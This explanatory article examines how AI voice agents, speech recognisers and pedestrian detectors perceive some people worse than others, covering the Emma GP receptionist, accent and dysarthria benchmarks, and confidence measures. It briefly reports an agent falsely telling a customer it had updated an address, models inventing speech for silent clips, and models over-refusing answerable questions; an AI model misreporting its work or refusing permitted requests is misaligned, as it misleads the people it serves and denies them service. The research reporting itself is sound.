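# How AI agents should act when they perceive the person in front of them unreliably

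## What does it mean for an agent to perceive a person unreliably?

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by booking an appointment, issuing a refund or steering a car. Voice agents, robots and driverless vehicles must perceive people to act for or around them, and they perceive some people much worse than others. A speech recogniser may work well for a newsreader but badly for a caller who has a strong regional accent or whose speech has been slowed by a stroke. A robot may misjudge a person who walks with a frame. Better training can narrow these differences, but until it eliminates them, we still have to ask whether an agent can detect that it is perceiving a particular person poorly, and what it should do when this happens in the middle of a call or at a kerb.

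### Emma in South Yorkshire

Some doctors' surgeries in and around Rotherham, in the north of England, use Emma, an AI receptionist from QuantumLoopAI, to answer the telephone. In August 2026 Healthwatch Rotherham, the local body that gathers patients' experiences of health care, reported that Emma coped badly with regional accents and speech impediments. Its manager, Kym Gleeson, told the BBC that the system "can't always understand" callers with a broad Yorkshire accent (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*). The Guardian reported that one patient hung up and gave up on booking an appointment. Others went to the surgery in person. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a woman recovering from a stroke that had left her speech fragmented and one side of her body weak. She needed the speakerphone because she could hold the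 handset with only one hand, but Emma asked her not to use it. After several attempts she registered with another practice, and the first surgery has since withdrawn the system.

The fullest account is *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), by the neighbouring watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, which covers Emma and similar systems across South Yorkshire. The problem patients raised most was that the system failed to understand them. One could not get her answers across in four calls. When the system cannot make out a word, it asks the caller to spell it, and may then ask them to spell it again in the alpha-bravo-charlie alphabet. Healthwatch Doncaster accepts that there is a good reason for this, since a wrong letter in a medicine's name could mean the wrong drug, but points out that the callers who have to do it are mostly people with the strongest accents and people whose names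 are uncommon in English. Another woman, in serious pain, rang for a same-day appointment, could not make herself understood and hung up in tears, and the surgery's figures include her call among those answered.

These complaints show that the failure happens at more than one surgery, but not how often it happens. Healthwatch Doncaster warns that people mostly get in touch when something has gone wrong. Not every complaint was about perception. In Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did July 2026* (2026), one person wrote that an elderly mother was shut out because she did not know how to use the AI receptionist.

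Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) reports QuantumLoopAI's reply that it had trained Emma on a wide range of accents and dialects, that Emma transfers a call to reception when it cannot understand the patient, and that anyone may ask for a member of staff at any time. The company added that more than 90% of callers noticed a better service. The surgeries had their own reasons for using Emma. At one, patients' main complaint had always been that nobody answered the phone, and another could not recruit or keep receptionists. A practice manager in Barnsley who had wanted to stop using Emma early on told Healthwatch Doncaster after six months that she would adopt it again, but other surgeries have switched the system off.

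The company's account and the patients' can both be true. Each surgery can set how many times a caller must ask before reaching a human, and QuantumLoop Technologies' *EMMA AI*, the supplier's entry in a government purchasing catalogue, lists "escalation thresholds" among the things a customer can change. An average above 90% also leaves room for a small group whom the system almost always misunderstands. The promise to transfer a caller whom Emma cannot understand is a harder problem, because it helps only when the system detects its own error. If the system mistakes one word for another and carries on, nothing triggers the transfer.

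Blaming the Yorkshire accent would be a mistake. Chris Montgomery, a dialectologist, told ShefNews that there is "no clear evidence" that the local accent is harder to interpret than others, and suggested sound quality or training as the cause. He was discussing another company's systems. A *perception gap* is the difference in a system's error rate between one group of people and another on the same task. It depends on both the system and the people, so a different system may show a different gap with the same speakers.

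### Four ways for a call to fail

Take an invented caller, Mrs Hague, who rings her surgery and says: "Please move my blood test from Tuesday to the fifteenth."

Suppose a lorry passes just as Mrs Hague says the date, and the noise leaves too little of the word for anyone to make out. The agent should ask her to say it again, because the lorry will have gone. Now suppose the line is quiet, but she says only that she wants to change her appointment, and she has two. Repeating herself would not help, so the agent should ask which appointment she means. In a third case, she gives the full sentence and the agent transcribes it perfectly, but the language model behind it books the fifteenth of the wrong month. Mrs Hague cannot fix that by speaking differently. Someone has to check the planned booking against the request or supply a better model.

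Suppose instead that the line is quiet, the request is complete and the model's reasoning is sound, but Mrs Hague has had a stroke and the system transcribes her "fifteenth" as "fifth". If the agent asks her to repeat the date, it will quite likely get "fifth" again, because neither her speech nor the recogniser has changed. A yes-or-no question ("Is it the fifth?") may help, as may the telephone keypad or a human being. Unlike a noisy line, an incomplete request or faulty reasoning, this failure recurs with the same person from one call to the next, which is what it means for an agent to perceive someone unreliably. The same is true of a robot or a car that keeps misreading someone's body or movement in good light with clean sensors.

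In real systems, several causes can occur together. In *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, the journalist Cellan-Jones describes visiting a surgery in West London where Emma had turned the name of a patient called Peter into "Pizza". When another patient there asked for medication, Emma did not ask which one, and staff had to ring back to find out. Better speech recognition would not fix the second failure, because the request itself was vague and Emma did not clarify it. The first could have come from Peter's voice or from a bad line, and it is impossible to tell which from the transcript alone.

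Researchers separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents in customer service, varies noise, accent and turn-taking separately. It found that even with clean audio and no interruptions, the agents of early 2026 completed far fewer tasks than a strong text model, so a failed call alone is weak evidence that the caller's speech was at fault. *From Text to Voice* (2026) sorts mistakes by whether the model wrongly decided whether to act, chose the wrong tool, or chose the right tool but filled in a value it misheard. Mrs Hague's "fifth" belongs in the last group. But a misheard value can come from noise or from a model that fits the speaker poorly, and telling the two apart requires comparing people on equally good lines.

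### From a wrong word to a wrong booking

A transcription tool only produces text, and a reader can often catch its mistakes. For example, a receptionist would not book an appointment for "Pizza". At the West London surgery, Emma did little more than ask the questions from an online form and record the answers. Staff then read the transcripts, rang patients and booked the appointments.

An agent can act without that reader. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that act on speech, describes a commercial product, Yuma Voice AI, which according to its maker's documentation changes addresses, cancels orders and issues refunds once the caller has confirmed aloud. In such a system, a mistaken "fifth" becomes an appointment on the fifth. This error is harder to spot than Pizza because the fifth is a valid date. The survey distinguishes producing a *tool call* (the structured instruction that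 a model writes for another program, such as a booking system), dispatching it, and establishing what happened afterwards. An agent in doubt can still stop after writing the instruction, before anything has changed.

Engineers build voice agents in two main ways. In a *cascade*, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a language model reads it and decides what to do, and a speech synthesiser voices the reply. If the recogniser scores "fifteenth" and "fifth" as similarly likely and outputs "fifth", the language model receives only "fifth", unless the engineers have arranged to pass on the uncertainty. An *end-to-end speech model* takes in the audio directly, so it can use hesitation and tone of voice, but it leaves no transcript in which someone could find the misheard word. Some of these newer models listen and speak at once and, according to *Voice Agents*, can write tool calls while the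 caller is still talking. Such an agent may draft the booking before Mrs Hague has finished correcting herself.

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its *word error rate*, which is the number of wrongly substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Mrs Hague's request has ten words. Suppose the transcript reads "move my blood test is from Tuesday to the fifth". It omits "please", adds "is" and replaces "fifteenth" with "fifth", which makes three errors in ten words, or 30%. The first two errors do no harm. If the recogniser had got only the date wrong, the word error rate would have fallen to 10%, but the booking would still have been wrong.

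Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured this effect for automatic speech recognition (ASR) in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*. They deliberately altered the transcripts of 594 spoken requests, matching the alterations by sentence, number and type of edit. Altering a number or a negation lowered the accuracy of the resulting tool calls by 21.9 to 25.7 percentage points, while control edits lowered it by 1.4 to 2.9. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), which tested financial voice assistants on British accents, found a similar pattern with real recognisers. The recogniser with the worst word error rate in the study, 49.8% with another voice talking over the speaker, still led to an exactly correct request 67% of the time, because most of its errors were filler and the financial keywords survived. Two callers with the same word error rate can therefore get very different results, and a gap in word error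 rate may understate or overstate the gap in how often bookings succeed.

Errors also add up over a call. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tests whether voice agents can collect details such as names, email addresses and medicines from simulated callers, and one wrong item fails the whole call. With three items to collect, the agents got 75% of single items right but only 53% of calls. If errors were independent, about 42% of calls would succeed (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The higher actual rate means that errors cluster in certain calls or certain systems. Agents did worst on medicines, succeeding in all three of three attempts in 1.7% of cases, compared with 46.7% for phone numbers. This lends some support to the surgeries' reason for asking patients to spell.

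### Doubt, and what to do with it

An agent needs some measure of its own doubt to hold back at the right moment. Many systems produce a *confidence score*, an estimate of how likely their output is to be right; a recogniser might give "fifth" a score of 0.8. The score is useful only to the extent that it has *calibration*, meaning that outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A score that is calibrated across all users may still be inaccurate for some of them. Suppose 100 calls each get a score of 0.8, with 90 from people the system handles well and 10 from people like Mrs Hague. If the system gets 75 of the 90 right and 5 of the 10, its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the score, but its accuracy for the smaller group is only 50%.

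*Abstention* is withholding an answer or action because of uncertainty. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the agent acts, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy in those cases. An agent that acts on 80 calls out of 100 and gets 76 of them right has a coverage of 80% and a selective accuracy of 95%. If it would have handled 12 of the other 20 correctly, those 12 are cases of *over-abstention*, and the callers repeated themselves or waited for a receptionist unnecessarily. Selective accuracy excludes all 20 calls, so if most of those callers share an accent or a disability, the agent can have high selective accuracy while hardly serving people in that group.

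At any moment, the agent can do one of four things. It can act on the information it has. It can ask the person to repeat something, spell it, or answer yes or no; the exchange in which a misunderstanding is noticed and corrected is called *repair*. It can pass the case to a human or another system, which the technical literature calls deferral. Or it can decline to act. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers test these systems, notes that no action is sometimes the correct outcome, and that an agent can pick the right tool and still be wrong to use it. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and to whom.

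An agent can hand a caller over to a person before anything goes wrong. Every surgery with a system like Emma can keep a list of phone numbers whose calls always go straight to a person, and practice managers told Healthwatch Doncaster that this list is among the most valuable things they have. Almost no patients know the list exists, and at some surgeries they can ask to join it only by email or an online form.

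The agent can also tell the person about its doubt alongside any of the four, but telling does not replace them. Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did August 2026* (2026) prints a comment from a man whose wife speaks Urdu and no English. Emma would not change language for his wife, and she could not get through to a receptionist. When he rang himself, Emma told him that it knew he spoke Urdu and found English difficult, but that it could currently speak only English. The supplier advertises 17 other languages, and Healthwatch Doncaster lists language among the settings that a surgery controls, so the surgery may not have turned Urdu on. Emma described the problem to him correctly, but his wife still could not reach her doctor by phone.

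## Whom do current systems perceive worst, and by how much?

To measure a perception gap, researchers have to give different people the same task on the same system and count the errors. Complaints like those about Emma don't provide that comparison. In the studies that do, people with severe speech disorders fare worst. In a comparison from September 2025, every commercial recogniser made more than one error for every two words these speakers said. Systems also make more errors with people who have dementia and people who speak English as a second language, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the system.

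### Changing the caller's voice

*τ-Voice*, which researchers at Princeton and the customer-service company Sierra published in March 2026, measures whether a voice agent completes a customer's request. It has 278 tasks: 114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer and a speech synthesiser gives it a voice. The agent must find the customer's account, follow the company's rules and change the records. At the end, a program compares the database with what it should contain. One agent told a customer it had updated a shipping address when it had changed nothing, which the test counts as a failure.

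The researchers tested end-to-end speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all released between December 2025 and February 2026. The three completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clean audio and American voices, and 26% to 38% with noise, accents and interruptions together. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%. For the retail tasks, the researchers also added each difficulty separately.

| Retail tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
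|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio, American voices | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered the agents' scores the most on average, though Google's agent lost only 1 point. OpenAI's lost 11 and xAI's lost 18, more than a third of its successes.

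An agent with a smaller gap between groups can still serve callers with accents worse. OpenAI's agent has a much larger gap than Google's, but it completed 60% of the tasks for callers with accents, while Google's completed only 45% for callers with American voices. On these figures, a shop whose customers mostly have accents would serve them better with OpenAI's agent.

The exact numbers are uncertain. With 114 retail tasks, Google's loss is about one task and xAI's is about twenty. Chance probably accounts for some of the difference, because xAI's agent did 9 points better with accents, noise and interruptions together than with accents alone, and noise and interruptions are unlikely to make an accent easier to follow. The 18-point figure for xAI may therefore be too high.

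The voices also differed in more than accent. All were synthetic. The two American voices were a calm man and an impatient woman. The other five included a woman in her eighties. For the remaining four, the synthesiser was instructed to make a Bangladeshi man speak slowly and sound far away, a Chinese woman speak fast, and a Senegalese man and an Indian woman sound hurried and annoyed. Some of the loss could therefore come from pace or sound quality, and the researchers call the accent result indicative rather than definitive. Recordings of real speakers on equally good lines would show how much of the loss is due to accent.

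Two raters also went through 91 failed calls to find the first serious mistake in each. Among tasks that most of the agents could do with clean audio but not under realistic conditions, 16 of 48 failures began with a transcription error and another 16 with faulty reasoning by the agent. The most common obstacle was identifying the customer. The agents were told to ask for names and email addresses letter by letter, and to ask again if the account did not come up, but they still got the letters wrong. They could do nothing else on the call without the account. The raters did not separate the failures by accent, so their results don't show how many callers got stuck because of their accent.

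### Speaking English as a second language

Studies of speech recognisers use real voices, and more of them. *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Roll and Graham, August 2025) compared ten recognisers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI. In one of the datasets, the Speech Accent Archive, everyone reads the same paragraph, so differences in wording cannot explain differences in error. Roll and Graham calculate that the ten models made 2.6 to 5.9 times as many errors with second-language speakers as with native speakers.

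Roll and Graham argue that the gap between native and second-language speakers grows as recognisers improve, which is true of the ratio between their error rates but not of the difference. On the archive's paragraph, the smallest version of OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of 3.6% for native speakers and 11.9% for second-language speakers, a little over three times as high. For the large version the rates were 0.9% and 4.2%, nearly five times as high, but the difference fell from 8.3 percentage points to 3.3. Second-language speakers are better off with the large version, which makes about a third as many errors on their speech. The ratio matters because, as it grows, second-language speakers account for a larger share of the remaining errors, so a developer who tests mainly on native speakers will see few of them.

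Error rates of 4% come from recordings of people reading aloud. In two collections of speech from English learners, the large Whisper model got about 13% to 14% of the words wrong. Neither collection includes native speakers for comparison, so the higher rates could reflect the recordings or what people said as well as their accents.

Error rates also vary with the speaker's first language. One of NVIDIA's models had an average error rate of about 10% for people whose first language is tonal, meaning that pitch distinguishes words, as in Mandarin or Vietnamese. Its rate was about 5.5% for people whose first language uses stress as English does. However, on Common Voice, a collection of recordings that volunteers make themselves, most models did almost equally well with native and second-language speakers. Roll and Graham suggest that the mixed quality of home recordings hides the difference.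 People who volunteer to record English sentences may also speak English unusually well.

The best-known figure on race comes from Koenecke and colleagues, who found in 2020 that commercial speech recognisers made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Companies have since replaced that technology, so the ratio shouldn't be quoted as current, but the problem persists. Scott, Liang and colleagues studied it again at the University of Washington in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), using recordings of Pacific Northwest English. They recommend training data that covers more of the ways people pronounce words. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) lists some of the places where such errors now appear: doctors' notes, court transcripts, school reading tests and job interviews scored by software.

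### Slurred speech and dementia

Dysarthria is slurred, slow or imprecise speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles. It can follow a stroke, as it did for Mrs Hague, or come with cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2026) ran 732 recorded sentences and phrases through eight commercial services on 17 and 18 September 2025. Four were conventional recognisers and four were multimodal language models, which take in audio as well as text and might in principle use context to work out an unclear word.

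| Word error rate | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

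Most services handled mild dysarthria about as well as typical speech, for which error rates below 5% are now routine. None was close to usable for severe dysarthria. The language models' use of context did not help there, and a Deepgram model tuned for medical vocabulary did no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because extra medical terms do not help a recogniser identify slurred consonants.

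The ranking of the services changes with severity. GPT-4o was the most accurate for mild dysarthria, but its error rate was 8 points higher than AssemblyAI's for severe dysarthria. A hospital that tested the services on its more intelligible patients would probably pick one that is worse for the patients who most need help.

Part of the gap came from the instructions the models were given. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini could not make out severely slurred English, they sometimes wrote the transcript in another language. Telling them to transcribe the English verbatim lowered GPT-4o's error rate for severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%, and GPT-4o Mini's from 66.0% to about 55%. Similar instructions did not consistently help the Gemini models.

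These figures come from only eight speakers, four of them with severe dysarthria. Five have cerebral palsy and three have ALS, so the recordings include nobody whose speech was affected by a stroke. The speakers wore head-mounted microphones, which give a cleaner signal than a telephone. Alsayegh and Masood left out utterances of one or two words, so the table doesn't show how well the services understand a plain "yes" or "no", which an agent would need to recognise if it asked Mrs Hague whether she meant the fifth.

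Dementia can also change how a person sounds. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) tested the small and medium versions of Whisper on recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa, such as "Alexa, turn off the bedroom light." The average error rate was about 12% for people with normal cognition, about 14% for people with mild cognitive impairment, and about 32% for people with dementia. The first two rates were too close to count as different. Error rates were higher for quieter and rougher voices.

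The extra errors were concentrated in commands for music, lights and other devices. For reminders, error rates were about the same for people with dementia as for everyone else. One reason may be that the device commands are short, so a single wrong word in "Alexa, play jazz" gives an error rate of 33%. But someone who cannot easily get out of a chair would use these same commands to control a room.

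The medium model reduced errors for everyone, most of all for people with dementia, so the gap would probably be smaller still with the larger recognisers that companies run on their servers. But the study also understates the problem. Everyone read from a script, so no one had to find the words. Cohn and colleagues also had to leave out two people with dementia who had so much trouble saying "Alexa", the wake word that starts the device listening, that they produced hardly any usable recordings. Error rates cover only recorded speech, so they miss people who never get the device to listen.

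### Hearing the words and judging the voice

A system can get every word right and still treat a speaker worse. Suppose two callers read out the same question about a bill, one with a southern English accent and one with a Polish accent, and the agent transcribes both perfectly. If it gives the first caller full advice and the second a less helpful answer because of the accent, its judgement is biased.

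A misheard caller can repeat a word, spell it or press a key, but repeating the question doesn't help someone whose accent lowers the quality of the advice. That person probably never learns that another caller got a better answer, and checking whether the agent understood the words wouldn't reveal the problem. The accent itself can influence the answer in an end-to-end speech model but not in a cascade, although transcription errors and dialect words can still affect a cascade's answer.

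Researchers can distinguish mishearing from biased judgement by playing the same script in different voices, checking what the model understood and comparing its answers. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared three speech models' answers to speakers with six accents and found that helpfulness varied by accent. LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful answers to southern British voices and its least helpful to eastern European ones, a gap of 0.59 points on the study's scale. For Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best answers overall, the gap between accents was 0.14 points. These gaps alone do not prove biased judgement, because a model that mishears part of a question will usually answer it less well too.

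Any bias of this kind would be hard to notice during a call, because speakers with different accents got equally respectful answers in 88% of the comparisons. The evidence for bias is also weaker than it looks from the first numbers. A language model did the scoring, and when the researchers had it pick the best and worst answers from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

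*VIBE* (2026) gives better evidence that the bias is a stable property of particular models. It measured how much speech models' answers changed with the speaker's accent, first on the Speech Accent Archive and then on a separate collection of 24 speakers with different first languages and different sentences. The models ranked in much the same order both times, with a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 means an identical order. The bias was largest when the models gave advice and smallest when they reviewed candidates.

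A model's answers can also change for reasons other than who is speaking. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions and found them fairly steady across men's and women's voices, but very sensitive to the language of the question and the order of the options. A model that changes its answer when the options are reordered will also answer two recordings differently for reasons unrelated to accent. Studies of accent bias therefore have to show that the differences between accents exceed this ordinary variation.

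### Pedestrians on camera

A driverless car's cameras feed a detector, a program that draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Engineers discard boxes that score below some threshold. The basic measure is the *miss rate*, the share of people in the images who are left without a box.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed from vehicles in 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.25, the best detector missed 5.6% of the pedestrians and the worst missed 41.9%. The researchers also worked out each pedestrian's pose from marked points on the body and compared miss rates between poses.

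On average, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people whose legs were apart or bent. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. Both results matter for road safety, because someone standing with legs together may be waiting to cross and someone seen from the side may already be crossing. When something covered a hip, knee or ankle, the miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for parts of the head.

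Here too, the size of the gap depended on the system. A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 6.4 points for the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, and by 32.9 points for YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector with no special training on pedestrians. For a detector called F2DNet, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 also increased the extra risk for people with their legs together, from 2.9 points to 10.8.

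These rates apply to single images. A vehicle photographs the same pedestrian many times as it approaches and may also carry radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so a system that misses 5% of people in single images won't necessarily miss 5% of people on the road. Most poses are also temporary, and someone standing still at a kerb will soon be walking, so only part of this gap comes from traits that stay with a person as an accent does.

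Age, sex and skin colour do stay with a person, but the evidence on them is older or more limited. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite two studies from 2019 that tested detectors now several generations old. One found that detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, and the other found 2.8% lower precision for people with darker skin in low light. A 2025 study they cite found a miss rate 1.19% higher for women than for men, and larger biases at night than by day, but it used fewer than 5,000 pedestrians from each of its image collections.

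The pose study did not label wheelchair users, and its results don't support a confident guess about them. A wheelchair user's knees are bent, and bent knees were associated with fewer misses. But a wheelchair user sits low, so a parked car is more likely to hide their legs, and hidden legs were associated with many more misses. Detectors also learn mostly from pedestrians who are on their feet, which could increase misses further. Only a test with wheelchair users can show which effect is larger.

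### How much depends on the system

The same set of accented voices lowered one agent's score by 1 point and another's by 18, so the accent alone does not explain the larger drop. Error rates on the same slurred recordings ranged from 52% to 69% across systems, and a single line of instructions lowered the error rate by 7 points. A company whose agent does badly with certain people cannot blame how they speak until it has tried other systems and settings.

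Speech recognition accuracy depends on the speaker. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine recent recognisers from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and three they had trained themselves. The systems differed in overall accuracy but mostly performed poorly for the same people. Limited proficiency in Dutch and severe motor impairments of speech reduced accuracy more than demographic or social differences did. The choice of recogniser therefore affects the size of the gap more than it affects which speakers are at a disadvantage. Updates don't reliably narrow the gap either, since some companies' updates left the differences between groups as large as before.

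Group averages are also a poor guide to how well a system will understand a particular caller. Among the four speakers with severe dysarthria whom Alsayegh and Masood studied, the average error rate across the eight services was 49.3% for one man and 77.5% for another. That 28-point difference is larger than the 17-point difference between the best service and the worst. Results varied even more from sentence to sentence. AssemblyAI, the best service for this group, had an average error rate of 51.8% with a standard deviation of 32 points, which means that it transcribed some sentences almost perfectly and got others almost entirely wrong. An agent that saw dysarthria noted on Mrs Hague's record would know to take care, but it would not know whether it had just heard the date correctly.

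## Can an agent tell when it is perceiving someone badly?

An agent can often tell that a call is going badly, but it usually cannot tell which word it misheard. If it hears Mrs Hague's "fifteenth" as "fifth", it can notice the mistake only if something in the system or the conversation differs from a call in which the patient really said "fifth".

### The recogniser's own confidence

A recogniser writes its transcript in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability and normally outputs the most likely one. That token's probability is the simplest confidence score. If "fifth" gets 0.55 and "fifteenth" gets 0.40, the agent has good reason to check. If "fifth" gets 0.97, the score gives it no reason to check, even if Mrs Hague said "fifteenth".

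In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested how well speech recognisers' confidence scores identify mistakes. They ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine recognisers, including Amazon's, Google's and Whisper, and treated every word with a score below a threshold as a suspected error. Depending on the recogniser, 41% to 55% of the suspected words were actually wrong, and 36% to 64% of the wrong words fell below the threshold.

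Amazon's recogniser made about 80 errors per 1,000 words. At its average rates, the agent would query about 86 of those words, of which about 45 would be errors and 41 would be correct. It would miss the other 35 errors. A live agent would do worse, because the researchers picked the best threshold for each transcript after seeing the right answers.

A measure called *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong word has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right word. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The nine recognisers scored between 0.68 and 0.87. Even 0.87 is less useful than it sounds, because right words vastly outnumber wrong ones, so a small share of right words with low confidence is enough to produce as many false alarms as real ones.

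Words the recogniser leaves out have no confidence score. If a caller says "not Tuesday" and the recogniser drops "not", every word in the transcript can have a high score while the meaning is reversed. Kuhn and colleagues had to exclude 7,489 omissions from their analysis because they had no scores.

Confidence was more informative over a whole recording. With all nine recognisers, recordings with lower average confidence contained more errors (rank correlations ranged from −0.42 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that confidence ranked the recordings perfectly by error). After several sentences, then, an agent may well notice that it is struggling to understand Mrs Hague, but it would not know whether the cause was the line or a poor fit between her speech and the recogniser. It would also have much less speech to judge from than three minutes of continuous talk. *Speech Emotion Recognition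 with ASR Integration* (2026) found that confidence scores vary with the recogniser, the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance, so the score for a one-word answer from a patient in pain is hard to interpret.

Kuhn and colleagues also tested whether the confidence scores help people find errors. They asked 36 native German speakers to correct transcripts while the audio played, sometimes with a wavy red line under low-confidence words. Participants removed 47% of the errors with no underlining, 48% with a moderate amount and 45% with a lot. Ten of the 16 who commented on the underlining found it irritating. The task was hard because participants couldn't replay the audio, but the result gives surgeries a reason to doubt that staff will catch Emma's mistakes by checking her low-confidence words.

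Engineers can train a language model to make better use of confidence scores. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained one to correct transcripts of dysarthric speech. Without confidence scores, it changed so many correct words that the word error rate on one set of recordings rose from 10.8% to 20.0%. With each word's score included next to it, the rate was 10.6%. A cascade that passes on the recogniser's confidence scores can therefore avoid some of these errors. But the recogniser also wrote "trained" for "trading" with a confidence of 0.96, and an agent that checks only low scores would have missed that error.

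Speech recognisers' confidence scores are often too high. In the test by Kuhn and colleagues, Google's recogniser had an average confidence of 0.94 but a word error rate of 24%. Omitted words account for part of that difference, but overconfidence is a known fault of modern recognisers. To measure it, researchers sort outputs into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its actual accuracy. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) reports that the worst band was off by 35 percentage points for plain token probability, and by 47 when whole words were scored. A small extra network, trained on 20,000 recordings like those in the test, cut these gaps to 7 and 12 points. A company could copy this method, but the test groups outputs by score rather than by speaker, so a recogniser could pass it and still be badly overconfident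 about the few speakers who have had a stroke.

### Hearing speech that isn't there

Models can fail to notice even when they can make out nothing at all. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with 192 questions about what the speaker says in clips that contained no intelligible speech. The right answer was always that nobody says anything, but ten of the models gave it in 8.4% of cases or fewer, and three never did. For one clip, MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!" and GPT-4o-Audio produced a passage about rising university tuition costs.

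The eleventh model, Llama-Omni2, scored 99.9%, but this probably doesn't reflect better recognition of the audio. In the example that Zhao and colleagues print, it replied that it had no access to the recording. A model that gave this reply whenever someone asked what a speaker said would get nearly full marks. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused many questions that could be answered from the audio, yet it made up speech for almost all of the empty clips.

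Companies have since replaced several of these models, but the fault persists. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (August 2026), a study of whispered speech, tested four other systems on files of noise, and they produced text for 25% to 36% of them. A system that the researchers had trained to represent how uncertain the signal was produced text for 4.5%.

A simple filter in front of the model also works well. In *SURE-Voice*, Geng (2026) first runs each clip through a small Whisper model and averages its token probabilities. If the average is below 0.65, or the clip is nearly silent, the speech model never receives it. On clips without usable speech, the filter raised the share of correct responses from at most 13% to 92% for all six speech models tested, and they did as well as before on real speech. Just instructing a model to abstain worked much worse. Qwen2-Audio then rejected nearly everything, and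 its accuracy on clear speech fell from 84% to 3%.

This filter would remove the lorry noise that drowned out Mrs Hague's date, but it would do little about the effect of her stroke on her speech, because her "fifteenth" is speech and the filter is designed to let speech through. Geng notes that it does not measure fairness across speakers, and the speech in the test came from people reading books aloud.

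Models also insert words that nobody said when transcribing real speech, and they do so more often for some accents. According to *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), the large version of Whisper inserted words at a rate of 9.6% for Indian-accented English, compared with 1.0% for American and 0.5% for Canadian accents. The medium version's rate for Indian accents was only 1.5%. Most of the large version's insertions were loops, in which it repeated the same phrase. Loops should be among the easiest perception errors to catch, since a program can check for repeated phrases or for more words than anyone could say in the length of the recording.

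### Sampling the answer ten times

A language model's output is partly random, so an engineer can run the same recording several times and see whether the answers agree. Suppose an end-to-end agent hears "fifth" in six of ten runs and "fifteenth" in the other four. The usual measure of disagreement is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of runs that gave each answer. Here it is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4), or about 0.67. If all ten runs agree, it is 0. *Semantic entropy* first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "the fifth" and "5th" do not count as disagreement.

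*Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compared five measures of uncertainty on three open speech models. On a broad test of speech, sound and music, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 for one model, while a measure based on the probability of the whole answer had 0.64. The probability measure does worse because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, each of them unlikely. But no measure was reliably best when the audio didn't contain the answer. On these questions, asking the model whether its own answer was right scored 0.79 for the same model and only 0.52 for a smaller model from the same family.

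They split a test of spoken language into questions about what the model heard and questions that required reasoning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72 on the hearing questions and 0.75 to 0.82 on the reasoning questions. This suggests that inconsistent answers are a less reliable sign of mishearing than of bad reasoning, though the difference was small on another benchmark, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

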